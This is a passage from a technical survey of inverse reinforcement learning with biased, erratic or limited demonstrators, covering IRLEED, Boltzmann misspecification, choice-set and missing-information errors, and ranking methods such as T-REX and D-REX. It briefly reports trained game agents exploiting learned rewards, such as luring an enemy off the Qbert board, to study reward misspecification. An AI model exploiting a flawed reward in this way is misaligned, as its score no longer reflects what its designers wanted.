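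ILEED can tolerate nine bad demonstrators out of ten because their errors are spread evenly over all the actions. As Pan and colleagues point out, it cannot represent a structured mistake. Beliaev and Pedarsani address this in IRLEED, which infers a reward instead of copying actions. IRLEED assumes that each demonstrator acts on a perceived reward r + εᵢ, where r is the shared reward and εᵢ is a personal bias, and chooses according to the Boltzmann model with a personal βᵢ, called precision. A large bias leads a demonstrator to pursue the wrong goal, while a low β makes their choices erratic. Setting every bias to zero and every β to one gives the ordinary maximum-entropy method.

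The algorithm adjusts the shared reward using the β-weighted differences between observed and predicted counts. It adjusts each person's bias using only that person's difference. It raises a person's β if they earned more than predicted under their own perceived reward, and lowers it if they earned less.

Beliaev and Pedarsani tested IRLEED in a grid world with five simulated demonstrators, using 121 combinations of bias and precision. On average, IRLEED's policies performed 30.3% better than those of the maximum-entropy method. Beliaev and Pedarsani also compared IRLEED with ILEED and with inverse soft-Q learning, an established method that treats all the data as coming from one expert.

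| Task and demonstrators | Inverse soft-Q | ILEED | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole, biased and erratic | 0.96 | 1.38 | 1.56 |
| Landing a spacecraft, biased and erratic | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.34 |
| Landing a spacecraft, unbiased and precise | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Space Invaders, a program and human players | 755 | 802 | 910 |
| Qbert, a program and human players | 8,182 | 5,511 | 9,336 |

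The first three rows give returns as a multiple of the best demonstrator's, and the last two give game scores. In all five cases, the methods learned from recordings alone, without practising the task. The advantage is large with biased demonstrators but disappears with good ones.

The results for the two video games are weaker evidence than they seem. The human players did at least as well as the program, and in Space Invaders they scored 1,801 on average to the program's 1,285. Their recordings were hard to use mainly because the colours and frame timing differed from the simulator's. The demonstrators in the other tests do make mistakes, but Beliaev and Pedarsani generated those mistakes at random and independently for each demonstrator. They also compared the inferred reward with the true one only in the grid world.

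### One careful and one careless demonstrator

The proof by Kim and colleagues covers only methods that fix each β before fitting the reward, but estimating each β from the data does not avoid the failure. The two-action example shows how badly this goes wrong and can be worked by hand. Suppose one careful demonstrator plays the better action, a1, 90% of the time, and one careless demonstrator always plays a2. For now, the example leaves out the biases and lets each demonstrator have any β from zero upwards.

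If the reward favours a1, some β gives the careful demonstrator exactly a 90% probability of playing a1, so the average log-likelihood is 0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1, or −0.33. The careless demonstrator never plays a1, so the best β is zero, which gives log ½, or −0.69. If the reward favours a2, the best β for the careful demonstrator is zero, which again gives −0.69. For the careless demonstrator, the probability of always playing a2 approaches one as β increases, so the log-likelihood approaches zero.

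| Reward favours | Careful demonstrator | Careless demonstrator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 (right) | −0.33 | −0.69 | −1.02 |
| a2 (wrong) | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

With twenty choices from each person, the data are more than 600 times as probable under the wrong reward as under the right one. The wrong reward fits better because the careless demonstrator is perfectly consistent, and perfect consistency is counted as perfect skill in the fit.

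The same calculation works for any group. Let p be the share of a1 in one demonstrator's choices. Fitting β gives this demonstrator a weight of

w(p) = log 2 + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This weight is zero for a demonstrator who picks each action half the time and 0.69 for one who always picks the same action. The fit adds up the weights of the demonstrators who prefer a1 and, separately, of those who prefer a2, and the larger sum determines the reward. The next table shows how many careless demonstrators cancel out one careful demonstrator who plays a1 90% of the time, both under this method and when everyone is given the same β.

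| Careless demonstrators play a1 | Same β for everyone | Separately fitted β |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 4 | 18.3 |
| 25% of the time | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 10% of the time | 1 | 1 |
| Never | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Estimating skill helps a lot when the bad demonstrators are erratic, as they were in the tests of ILEED, but it makes the results worse when they are more consistent than the good ones.

### Can the bias term repair this?

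IRLEED could in principle describe the careless demonstrator correctly, as acting consistently on a biased view of the reward, but it could equally describe the careful demonstrator as the biased one. If the biases are unrestricted, both descriptions reach a total of −0.33, the best possible, and so does a constant shared reward with all the preferences moved into the biases. To guard against this, Beliaev and Pedarsani penalise large biases, assuming that each person's reward differs only slightly from the shared one.

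In the two-action example, each person's bias could be penalized by λ times its square, with bias measured as a change in the difference Δ between the two rewards. Δ has to be fixed at +1 or −1, because otherwise the fit could make the penalty negligible by shrinking all the rewards and raising the β's to compensate. The careless demonstrator needs a bias just beyond −1 to prefer a2 if Δ is +1, and the careful demonstrator needs a bias just beyond +1 to prefer a1 if Δ is −1. The penalty is λ either way, so the two rewards tie. Once λ exceeds about 0.37, the fit does better under the wrong reward by leaving out the bias and treating the careful demonstrator as random, which again gives −0.69. The right reward can't match that, so it can at best tie for any λ.

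The order of the updates doesn't help either. In their grid world, Beliaev and Pedarsani fit the shared reward first and then adjust the biases and precisions. If we start here with no biases and every β equal to one, the first fit gives Δ = −0.20 and predicts that both demonstrators will play a1 45% of the time. Under this reward, the careful demonstrator does worse than predicted and the careless one does better, so the next step lowers the careful demonstrator's β and raises the careless one's.

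The penalty does work well for a different kind of group. The slope of the likelihood with respect to the shared reward is the sum of its slopes with respect to the individual biases. At the best fit, the shared reward's slope is zero. Each bias's slope must balance the slope of its squared penalty, which is proportional to the bias. So, if nothing else restricts the shared reward, the fitted biases add up to zero:

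Σ εᵢ = 0

The shared reward is the average of the rewards that the demonstrators seem to be pursuing. This average is a good estimate when the true biases are drawn from a distribution centred on zero, as they were in Beliaev and Pedarsani's grid world. In the two-action example, one demonstrator has no bias and the other has a large one, so the true biases do not average to zero.

### When to trust the likelihood

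The assumptions these cases need depend on what the method fits. With pooled data from a one-step problem, the better action only has to be the most common one. If the method also estimates each person's precision, people who prefer worse actions must be few or erratic. That is plausible for beginners who make mistakes in different places, but not for experienced staff with a bad habit, who would get the most weight. If the method estimates biases too, they must roughly cancel across the group. If one person in ten has a large bias, the average shifts by only a tenth of it, but a bias that everyone shares shifts the average by the full amount.

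Outside information about skill can replace some of these assumptions. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot requests extra demonstrations that focus on task features it does not yet understand. The method fits one reward to both the original and the extra demonstrations, but assigns a high β to those features in the extra set because the robot asked the person to attend to them. Since the high β is based on that request, a consistent mistake in the original set cannot produce it.

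Likelihood methods use limited data efficiently when their assumptions hold, a strength Kim and colleagues acknowledge. But a good fit is not evidence that the assumptions hold, since the wrong reward fitted better in the two-action example. The helicopter group could check their result by testing it in flight and asking the pilot to judge it. Someone who infers a reward from taxi routes has no such check unless the drivers or their passengers can judge the routes that score highest under that reward.

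## Demonstrators who share the same error

A person who plans only a few steps ahead will walk to a small reward nearby and miss a larger one farther away. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulates such a demonstrator on an icy five-by-five grid, where falling into a hole loses 10 points and two cells hold rewards worth between 0 and 4. The observer knows the layout and has to infer what the two rewards are worth. Someone who looks at most four steps ahead sees only the nearer one and heads for it. Under the Boltzmann model, this person is assumed to have weighed both rewards, so the trip is probable only if the nearer reward is worth about as much as the other, or more. Other people with the same short horizon make the same trip, so when the farther reward is larger, each repetition adds evidence for the wrong conclusion.

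A simplified version shows how large the effect can be. The near reward is worth 1 and the far one 4, but the observer initially considers all 25 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 4 equally likely. Each trip is a single choice, with no slipping or discounting, and β is 10, the value Chan and colleagues use when they test the Boltzmann model. Under the true reward, the model gives a trip to the near cell a probability of about 10⁻¹³. The log loss in the table is minus the natural logarithm of the observer's final probability for the true reward, so lower is better.

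| What the observer sees | Model of the demonstrator | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 3.2 |
| A far-sighted person walks to the far reward | Boltzmann | 2.5 |
| A short-sighted person walks to the near reward | Short-sighted | 3.0 |
| A short-sighted person walks to the near reward | Boltzmann | 32.5 |

With the right model, the observer learns only that the near reward is not worthless, which rules out five possibilities. An observer using the Boltzmann model is far worse off after seeing a single trip than before seeing any.

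### Errors that help if the observer knows them

Chan and colleagues used simulated demonstrators because nobody knows a real person's true reward, so they couldn't have checked the inference against it. They started from the Bellman update, which sets the value of a state to the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. They changed one part of it at a time to produce eight kinds of irrational demonstrator, including random, short-sighted, optimistic and loss-averse ones. They tested each kind at several strengths in 20 random problems with ten states and 64 possible rewards, using exact Bayesian inference on up to 30 steps of behaviour.

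When the observer knew the exact error, every kind of irrationality except loss aversion could make the inference better than it was with a perfect demonstrator. Behaviour carries information about the reward to the extent that it changes with the reward, and a mistake can make it change more. In the grid, a perfect planner heads for a reward of 4 whether the nearer one is worth 1 or 0, but someone who plans five steps ahead takes the nearer one if it is worth anything, so the observer can tell whether it is.

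The same thing happened in a simulation of a car merging into traffic, with four possible rewards. The last two columns come from a separate method that returns a single estimate. Similarity measures how well the estimated weights match the true ones, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Similarity | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
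| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

With four equally likely rewards, the log loss before any observation is 1.386. It stays close to that after observing the driver who plans farthest ahead, who reveals almost nothing about the reward because they merge between the same two cars under all four. The other drivers leave the road to overtake if they care enough about speed.

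The benefit depends on the strength of the error. Chan and colleagues compared each kind of error at its most informative strength, and many other strengths made inference worse. The benefit also depends on the observer having a precise model of the error. When the observer assumed the Boltzmann model instead, the damage was much greater than any difference between the kinds of irrationality, and inference could be worse than if the observer had ignored the demonstrations.

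A rough model of the error often avoided most of this damage. In many cases, an observer who knew the kind of error but not its strength still did better than with the Boltzmann model, as did one who mistook a fixed planning horizon for steep discounting or the reverse. But each simulated demonstrator had only one kind of error, and the observer was told which. Real people make several kinds of error at once, and much of the difficulty is finding out which ones.

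### How accurate the model has to be

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how rough a model of the demonstrator can be and still be good enough. It first shows that for any problem with continuous actions, any record of demonstrations and any assumed model, one can construct a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but for whom the squared error of the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

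Hong and colleagues give an example with a single state, where an action is a number between 0 and 1 and a parameter θ determines whether high or low numbers earn more. The record contains one action, 1, so an observer using the Boltzmann model infers that θ is close to 1. The real demonstrator follows the same model with one exception. When θ is almost 0, the demonstrator is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose an action in a tiny interval around 1. If the interval is 10⁻¹² wide, this still happens less than once in a thousand choices, so the demonstrator's policy is nearly identical to the model's. Yet the recorded action is now far more probable if θ is almost 0 than if θ is close to 1, as the observer inferred. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall exactly on the recorded actions and such a demonstrator would rarely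 produce such a record.

Their good news is a bound on the average squared error:

E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

Here θ* is the true reward parameter, θ̂ is the maximum-likelihood estimate, π* is the demonstrator's real policy and π̃ is the assumed one. The KL divergence measures how far the assumed probabilities are from the real ones, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. The bound on the squared error is linear in this divergence, so the error itself may shrink only with the square root of the divergence.

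The bound assumes that a single reward fits best under the demonstrator's real policy, which sets aside the ambiguities of scale and shaping. It also assumes strong log-concavity, meaning that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards everywhere, by at least an amount c, as the reward parameters vary. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a parameter rises cannot become attractive again as the parameter rises further. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a three-by-three grid, where going up is best if the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

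With unlimited data, the estimate θ̂ maximises the average log-likelihood under the assumed model. Because of the curvature, the average log-likelihood at the true reward θ* is lower by at least (c/2)‖θ̂ − θ*‖². No model can have a higher average log-likelihood than the policy that generated the data, and the assumed model at θ* is below that maximum by exactly the KL divergence. So (c/2)‖θ̂ − θ*‖² cannot exceed the KL divergence.

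In the earlier two-action problem with β = 1, c is about 0.197. If a1 is better by the maximum of 1, the model predicts that a demonstrator plays it 73% of the time. For someone who always plays a2, the divergence is 1.31 and the bound is 13.4. The squared error reaches 4 for this demonstrator, but it can never exceed 4 in this problem, so the bound rules nothing out. For someone who plays a1 53% of the time, the bound is 0.93, which is small enough to guarantee that the estimate ranks the actions correctly. The theorem therefore gives a useful bound for moderate departures from the model, but not for a consistent preference for the worse action.

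Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for particular biases, but very loosely. For false beliefs about where actions lead, the bound is the size of the error in those beliefs multiplied by 2|A|R/(1 − γ)², where |A| is the number of actions, R is the largest reward and γ is the discount factor. In their grid experiments, which have five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, this multiplier is 75,000.

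The experiments are more reassuring. On three grids, simulated demonstrators either underestimated a 30% chance of slipping or discounted the future too steeply. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, they misjudged the engines or were still learning, and the observer had to infer where the landing pad was. In each case, small divergences between the assumed model and the demonstrator went with small reward errors. Ten people also played a simplified version of the game. They tended to underestimate gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate them. The reward error fell as the researchers moved the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards this imitation.

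However, the experiments improved the model by mixing in the right answer. In practice, an observer would need to predict how people behave under every candidate reward, including ones that nobody has pursued. The experiments also inferred only one number each time, so they provide little evidence about rewards with many parts.

### Options the demonstrator did not have

An observer can also be wrong about which options the demonstrator considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two packs infers that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. But if the shopper considered only the expensive pack, they would have bought it whatever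 their reward, so the purchase carries no information about that reward. The reopened bridge that no driver knows about is the same kind of case.

Freedman and colleagues simulated people choosing routes through grids with lava, and a robot with a wrong list of the routes open to the people. Regret is the return this robot loses compared with one that has the right list. They ran 24 trials for each kind of mistake in the list.

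| Was the best route open to the person? | The robot's list | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too short | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too long | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly overlaps the true list | −0.001 |
| No | Too long | 0.228 |
| No | Partly overlaps the true list | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the high averages come from a few very bad cases. In one such case, a person has two poor routes and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list of the person's options omits the worse route and wrongly includes shorter, safer ones. The chosen route is the worst on that list, so the robot infers that the person wants long trips through lava.

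Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is zero if the person would make the same choice from either list and each list is equally likely to be the person's or the robot's. This explains the symmetry of the first two rows, but a shared blind spot always causes errors in the same direction. They suggest giving the robot a long list, which makes the worst case less likely. This would not help in the peanut example, where the robot's list is already too long.

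### Information missing from the record

Demonstrators who make no error can appear to make one when the data omit information they used. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine doctors who correctly give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B to everyone else. If the record omits blood pressure, standard methods infer that B is better and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time.

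A program that acts on such a conclusion can do much worse than the people it learned from. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which a driver responds when the car in front brakes, but the record omits the braking. The policy based on the inferred reward gets half as much reward as the driver.

Benac and colleagues estimate how much information would have to be missing for the demonstrators to be near-optimal. Their method first fits one reward to all the records and holds it fixed. It then adds a separate adjustment to the reward for each patient or journey, with a penalty on its size, until the recorded actions look nearly optimal. In simulated navigation, the adjustments averaged 1.2 when one hidden yes-or-no fact determined one turn, 1.1 when one fact determined two turns, and 2.7 when two separate facts determined the two turns. The size of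 the adjustments therefore reflected how much information was missing, not just how many decisions were puzzling.

The method was also applied to intensive-care records of treatment for low blood pressure. With all the recorded variables, the average adjustment was 5.6. With time as the only variable, it was 13.7, and adding a few variables that predict treatment poorly barely changed it. The share of treatments that the fitted policy matched rose to about 90% in all three cases, but this is weak evidence because a separate adjustment for each patient would improve almost any fit.

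The method cannot show that information is missing, because it assumes that the doctors are near-optimal. If a quarter of them had chosen badly, it would still attribute their choices to missing information. Benac and colleagues acknowledge that the choice between the two explanations depends on whether one trusts the record or the doctors.

### Separating goals from errors

The impossibility result of Armstrong and Mindermann applies here too. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, where a planner is any rule that turns rewards into behaviour. The trip to the near reward fits at least four such descriptions:

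- The person prefers the far reward but looks only four steps ahead.
- The person prefers the near reward and plans perfectly.
- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- The person wants to avoid everything on this route and always picks the worst action.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They argue that the true description is longer than the degenerate ones because it must also specify how strong each human bias is and when it applies. The fixed routine needs hardly more than a program for the behaviour itself. Reversing both the reward and the planner, as in the two-action example, leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only two minus signs to the program.

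That last step is the weakest, and they present it as a conjecture. A complicated description can still be the shortest one available. If people pursue goals with imperfect planning, the shortest program for their behaviour might itself separate the goals from the planning, and the degenerate descriptions would be slightly longer because they add to that program. A prior that halves the probability for every extra bit would then favour the true description by about 1,000 to 1 if the two minus signs took ten bits. But the number of bits depends on the programming language, and no observed behaviour could correct a bad choice of language.

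A broader objection is that the argument would also undermine physics. One can rewrite any physical theory with pairs of changes that cancel out, yet scientists use simplicity successfully. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, whose author also co-wrote the impossibility result, replies that physicists can use theories with identical predictions interchangeably. The choice between rewards does matter, because a program that maximises a reward behaves very differently from one that maximises its opposite. This reply seems right. Even if simplicity does favour the true description, the observer needs some reason beyond its fit to the demonstrations to trust it.

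People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share assumptions that one could give to a program. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman had already tried something similar in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). Their method infers people's preferences together with their false beliefs and a form of discounting that makes them change their minds as a reward gets closer. When a few actions fit several explanations, the method keeps every explanation and weights each by its plausibility. This works because they limited the possible errors in advance.

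### What a tolerance can do

A tolerance is a weaker assumption because it limits how much return an error loses without describing the error. In the simplified grid, the short-sighted person collects 1 point per trip instead of 4, a suboptimality gap of 3. A tolerance of ε keeps every pair of rewards in which the far reward exceeds the near one by at most ε.

| Tolerance | Pairs kept, out of 25 | Is the true pair among them? |
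|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | No |
| 1 | 19 | No |
| 2 | 22 | No |
| 3 | 24 | Yes |

The observer has to keep almost every candidate to keep the true reward. If the far reward were worth only 2, the demonstrators would lose less by their error, and a tolerance of 1 would keep the true reward while ruling out six pairs. Kim and colleagues explicitly assume that no declared tolerance excludes a reward they want to recover.

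If a thousand people make the same trip with the same tolerance, the same 24 pairs of reward values remain possible as if one person had made it, so adding people who share an error does not make the inference worse. But the near reward is worth more in some of these pairs and the far reward in others, so we cannot tell whether these people are short-sighted or prefer what is nearby.

Missing information makes tolerances harder to set. Suppose the right treatment is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. The doctors always earn 1, so their true gap is zero. If the record omits blood pressure, A is worth 0.25 on average and B is worth 0.75, and the doctors seem to give A to a random quarter of their patients. They appear to earn 0.625, which is 0.125 less than they would earn by always giving B. A tolerance of zero is correct for these doctors, but it would exclude the averaged reward. To include that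 reward, the observer would have to allow a gap of 0.125, even though the doctors actually lose nothing.

In the grid, a trip from a different starting point would help more than further trips of the same kind. Suppose the short-sighted person starts from a cell where both rewards are in view and walks to the one worth 4. Short-sightedness doesn't affect this trip, so a tolerance of zero is reasonable for it. With a tolerance of 3 for the original trips, the old and new trips together leave 14 pairs. In all of them, the reward that was out of view on the original trips is worth at least as much as the other.

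## Ranked games and a joystick-driven robot: learning from order and progress

An observer who knows which demonstrations are better no longer has to assume that frequent behaviour is good. In the two-action example, suppose someone truthfully reports, for each of the m careless demonstrators, that the careful one does better. The careful demonstrator plays a1 90% of the time and the careless ones never do, so their average rewards differ by 0.9Δ. If each report has probability σ(0.9Δ), the log-likelihood of all m reports is m log σ(0.9Δ). This is highest at Δ = 1, the largest value allowed, so each additional careless demonstrator now adds evidence for the right answer.

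### Learning from ranked play

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, built a method called T-REX on this idea. It starts from a list of demonstrations ordered from worst to best, and it uses only the states they pass through, not the actions. A neural network gives each state a reward. If Rᵢ is the total reward of demonstration i, the model says that a judge prefers j to i with probability

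P(j over i) = exp(Rⱼ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

T-REX picks the reward that makes the given ranking most probable. This is still maximum likelihood with a Boltzmann formula, but the formula now models the person who ranks the demonstrations instead of the demonstrators. The demonstrators can all be bad, even in the same way, as long as some are less bad than others and the ranking is mostly right. A constant reward fits such a ranking poorly because it gives two clips of equal length the same total, and so an equal chance of being ranked higher.

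The main test used eight Atari games. For each game, the researchers recorded 12 playthroughs by a program at different stages of learning and ranked them by their true scores. They hid the score and the number of lives from the reward network. For most games, they trained it on 6,000 pairs of short clips. A new program then learned to play by maximising the fitted reward. The table gives results for six of the games, each from the best of three training runs.

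| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Qbert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, while two imitation methods scored below the best demonstration in all eight. Such an improvement over the demonstrations was new in 2019 for games this complex, at least without access to the true score or human feedback during training.

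However, a high score does not show that the fitted reward was right. In Qbert, the program scored repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that no demonstration contained. The fitted reward predicted scores poorly in that game, so the program probably found the trick by luck. In Pong, the fitted reward was higher for long games that neither side clearly won. Pan and colleagues point out that whenever a reward is learned first and maximised afterwards, the new program may reach states that no demonstration covered, where the reward is a guess.

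The ranking doesn't have to be perfect. On a simulated hopping robot, T-REX tolerated about 15% of the pairs being in the wrong order. When paid online workers ranked the Atari recordings from video, their rankings matched the true scores on 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. For the simulated robots, sorting the recordings by date usually worked about as well as sorting them by score, since a learner's later attempts tend to be better. When trained on human novices' recordings ranked by true score, T-REX beat the best player in three of five games.

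### Rankings made by adding noise

Ranking demonstrations takes effort, and old recordings often have no ranking. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces D-REX, which generates a ranking automatically. D-REX first trains a policy to copy the demonstrators. It then runs this policy with increasing amounts of noise, replacing some of its actions with random ones, and ranks runs with less noise higher. T-REX learns a reward from this ranking. States that become rarer as the noise increases receive a high reward, and features that are equally common at every noise level do not affect the reward.

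Across nine tasks, seven of them Atari games, D-REX beat the best demonstration in all but Pong. On a simulated running robot, it learned a policy that scored 973 from a single demonstration that scored 188. In Qbert, it won by exploiting a known loophole. Excluding Qbert, its Atari scores were on average 39% higher than those of the best demonstrations.

Brown and colleagues also give a condition under which the learner is sure to do better than the demonstrators. With returns measured as discounted averages, it is

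gap > D + 2E

Here the gap is how far the demonstrators fall short of the optimal policy, on average, under the true reward. E is the largest error of the learned reward in any state. The learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most one, and D is the largest difference in any feature's discounted average between the learner's policy and the optimal one. The two policies' returns under the learned reward therefore differ by at most D. Errors in the learned reward can shift each policy's return by at most E, so the learner's true gap is at most D + 2E, and the learner outperforms any policy with a larger gap. It is guaranteed to beat the best demonstration only if the smallest gap among the demonstrations exceeds D + 2E.

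Worse demonstrators are therefore easier to beat. But the condition is of little use for deciding whether to trust a learned reward, because checking it requires knowing the true reward and the optimal policy. It is also nearly circular, since a small D means the learner already behaves much like an optimal policy.

D-REX assumes that adding noise to the copied policy makes it worse, rather than that the demonstrators are optimal. This was roughly true in all nine tasks, though Pan and colleagues doubt that it holds in more complex ones. It fails even in the two-action example. With two careless demonstrators, a1 makes up 30% of the pooled data, and the copied policy chooses it equally often. Random play raises this to 50%, so noise improves the policy, but D-REX still ranks the noisier runs lower. Each comparison then has a likelihood of about σ(−0.2Δ), with the exact coefficient depending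 on the noise levels, and the estimate goes all the way to Δ = −1. T-REX would get this case right if a person supplied the ranking.

### Three true comparisons and a wrong reward

A correct ranking can also mislead if it is incomplete. Kim and colleagues prove this with a problem that has one state and three actions. The true reward is 1 for a1 and 0 for a2 and a3. A good demonstrator always plays a1, and a bad one always plays a3. Two middling demonstrators play a1 with a small probability ρ and otherwise play a2. With ρ = 0.01, the average rewards are 1 for the good demonstrator, 0.01 for each middling one and 0 for the bad one.

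The estimator receives three comparisons, all true: each of the middling demonstrators is better than the bad one, and so is the good one. Writing r₁, r₂ and r₃ for the rewards, which must be non-negative and sum to one, the log-likelihood is

L = 2 log σ(0.01r₁ + 0.99r₂ − r₃) + log σ(r₁ − r₃)

Moving reward from a3 to a2 increases both brackets, so r₃ is zero at the best fit. Setting r₁ = t and r₂ = 1 − t gives

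L(t) = 2 log σ(0.99 − 0.98t) + log σ(t)

At t = 0, the slope is 0.5 − 1.96σ(−0.99), or about −0.03. The function is concave, so it falls as t increases, and the best fit is t = 0. The estimate gives all the reward to a2, so the truly optimal policy appears to lose 1, the most it can.

The true reward fits the comparisons badly because it makes the middling demonstrators hardly better than the bad one. Under it, each has only a 50.25% chance of being preferred to the bad one. If a2 has all the reward, that chance rises to 73%, but the good demonstrator ties with the bad one, so its chance of being preferred falls from 73% to 50%. Because there are two middling demonstrators and only one good one, the wrong reward makes the three comparisons 1.44 times as probable as the true reward does. Kim and colleagues separately consider treating the comparisons as hard constraints with a positive margin,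 which would rule out the tie.

The data include an optimal demonstrator, but no comparison between that demonstrator and the middling ones. Adding the missing comparisons changes the answer.

| Comparisons supplied | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original three | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Also: good over one middling demonstrator | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Also: good over both middling demonstrators | 1 | 0 | 0 |

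One extra comparison makes a1 the best action again, and two recover the true reward exactly. The T-REX experiments drew their pairs from a complete ranking, which would have included the omitted comparisons. Those would also have been the easiest to judge, since the average rewards being compared are 1 and 0.01. Still, gaps like this could easily arise in practice, for instance if a company compares every worker with the same poor baseline but never compares workers with each other.

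The small scale of the rewards explains only part of the error. If they may sum to 10 instead of 1, the original three comparisons give a1 about 47% of the total and a2 about 53%, which is still the wrong order. The number of comparisons matters more. With only one middling demonstrator, a1 is narrowly ahead. If four middling demonstrators are compared with the bad demonstrator and only one with the good demonstrator, a2 is ahead again. The result therefore depends on frequency again, this time on how often each kind of demonstrator appears in a comparison.

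This also limits a more encouraging result from the D-REX paper, that each random comparison halves the remaining volume of possible rewards on average, so seven would remove about 99% of it. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample such comparisons in practice. In the three-action problem, two of the three comparisons are identical.

Kim and colleagues' own method succeeds on these data, but it also uses more information than the ranking method. They set the good demonstrator's tolerance to zero, which declares it optimal. Anyone who knew this would also know that it does at least as well as the middling demonstrators, and could have given the ranking method that comparison. More basically, as they also point out, ranking works only if some demonstrators are better than others. The twenty drivers who each know a different shortcut may all be equally good overall, in which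 case ranking them would provide no information.

### Demonstrators limited by a joystick

Sometimes the interface prevents anyone from giving a good demonstration. A joystick may let a person move a robot arm along only one axis at a time, so even a skilled operator produces slow, jerky movements, although the arm can move along all its axes at once. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation, in which demonstrators do as well as the interface allows but have a large suboptimality gap compared with what the robot could do.

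Fitting a reward to the demonstrators' actions would make slow movements look desirable, so Li and colleagues ignore the actions and reward progress through states. They train a network f to estimate how close a state is to the goal. A state that a demonstrator visited n steps before reaching the goal gets the value δⁿ, where δ is slightly below one. With δ = 0.95, the start of a 32-step demonstration has a value of 0.19, its midpoint 0.44 and the goal 1. The robot's reward for moving from s to s′ is f(s′) − f(s). Faster routes are favoured only because later rewards are discounted; without discounting, the rewards on every route to the goal would have the same total.

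An earlier version of this idea assigned a value near zero to every state outside the demonstrations, which discouraged the robot from trying shortcuts. Li and colleagues' method, LfCD-GRIP, fills in the missing values as the robot explores:

1. Run the network several times on each new state, switching off random parts of it each time. If the answers vary no more than they do for the demonstrators' states, count the estimate as reliable.
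2. Find stretches of the robot's own path that begin and end in reliable states, and let the estimated number of steps to the goal change evenly between them.
3. Use few of these filled-in values at first and more as training proceeds. Without this precaution, the robot failed to learn one of the simulated tasks.

Suppose the robot leaves the demonstrated route 20 steps from the goal and rejoins it four moves later, 12 steps from the goal. The three states in between are labelled as 18, 16 and 14 steps away. The robot gets credit for eight steps of progress in four moves, and this encourages it to take the shortcut again.

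In a grid where the demonstrator could move in only four directions, the demonstrated path took 32 steps. The robot could also move diagonally, and with LfCD-GRIP it averaged 25.2 steps, close to the minimum of 24. No other method beat the demonstrator. In a maze where the demonstrators could use only a tenth of the available acceleration, they averaged 264 steps. LfCD-GRIP cut this to about 100, but the earlier progress reward already cut it to 113, so most of the gain there came from rewarding progress rather than from filling in values. Adding a per-step penalty to the earlier method barely helped.

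For a test on a real robot arm, people used a game controller to record 550 demonstrations in simulation, moving the simulated arm along one axis at a time to grasp and lift a cube. A policy that copied them took 100 seconds on the real arm. LfCD-GRIP took 11 seconds according to one version of the paper and 12 according to another. This is strong evidence that a robot can overcome a limitation that all its demonstrators share.

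Instead of assuming that demonstrators act optimally, the method assumes that the task is finished when the robot reaches a recognisable goal and that the demonstrators reached the right one. The short-sighted walker from the icy grid would break the second assumption. If everyone walks to the nearer, smaller reward, the robot learns to get there faster. The method also cannot identify the reason for a detour. Steering around a vase produces the same kind of record as taking a roundabout route because of the joystick, so unless the demonstrations contain other signs of the danger, the robot may learn to take the more direct route.

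### Separating the task from the style

Demonstrators may also differ in how they like to do a task as well as in how skilled they are. REPRESENT, which Xue, Chen and Gombolay (2025), in *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators*, introduced, gives the demonstrators of style i the reward

Rᵢ = R₀ + αᵢR̃ᵢ

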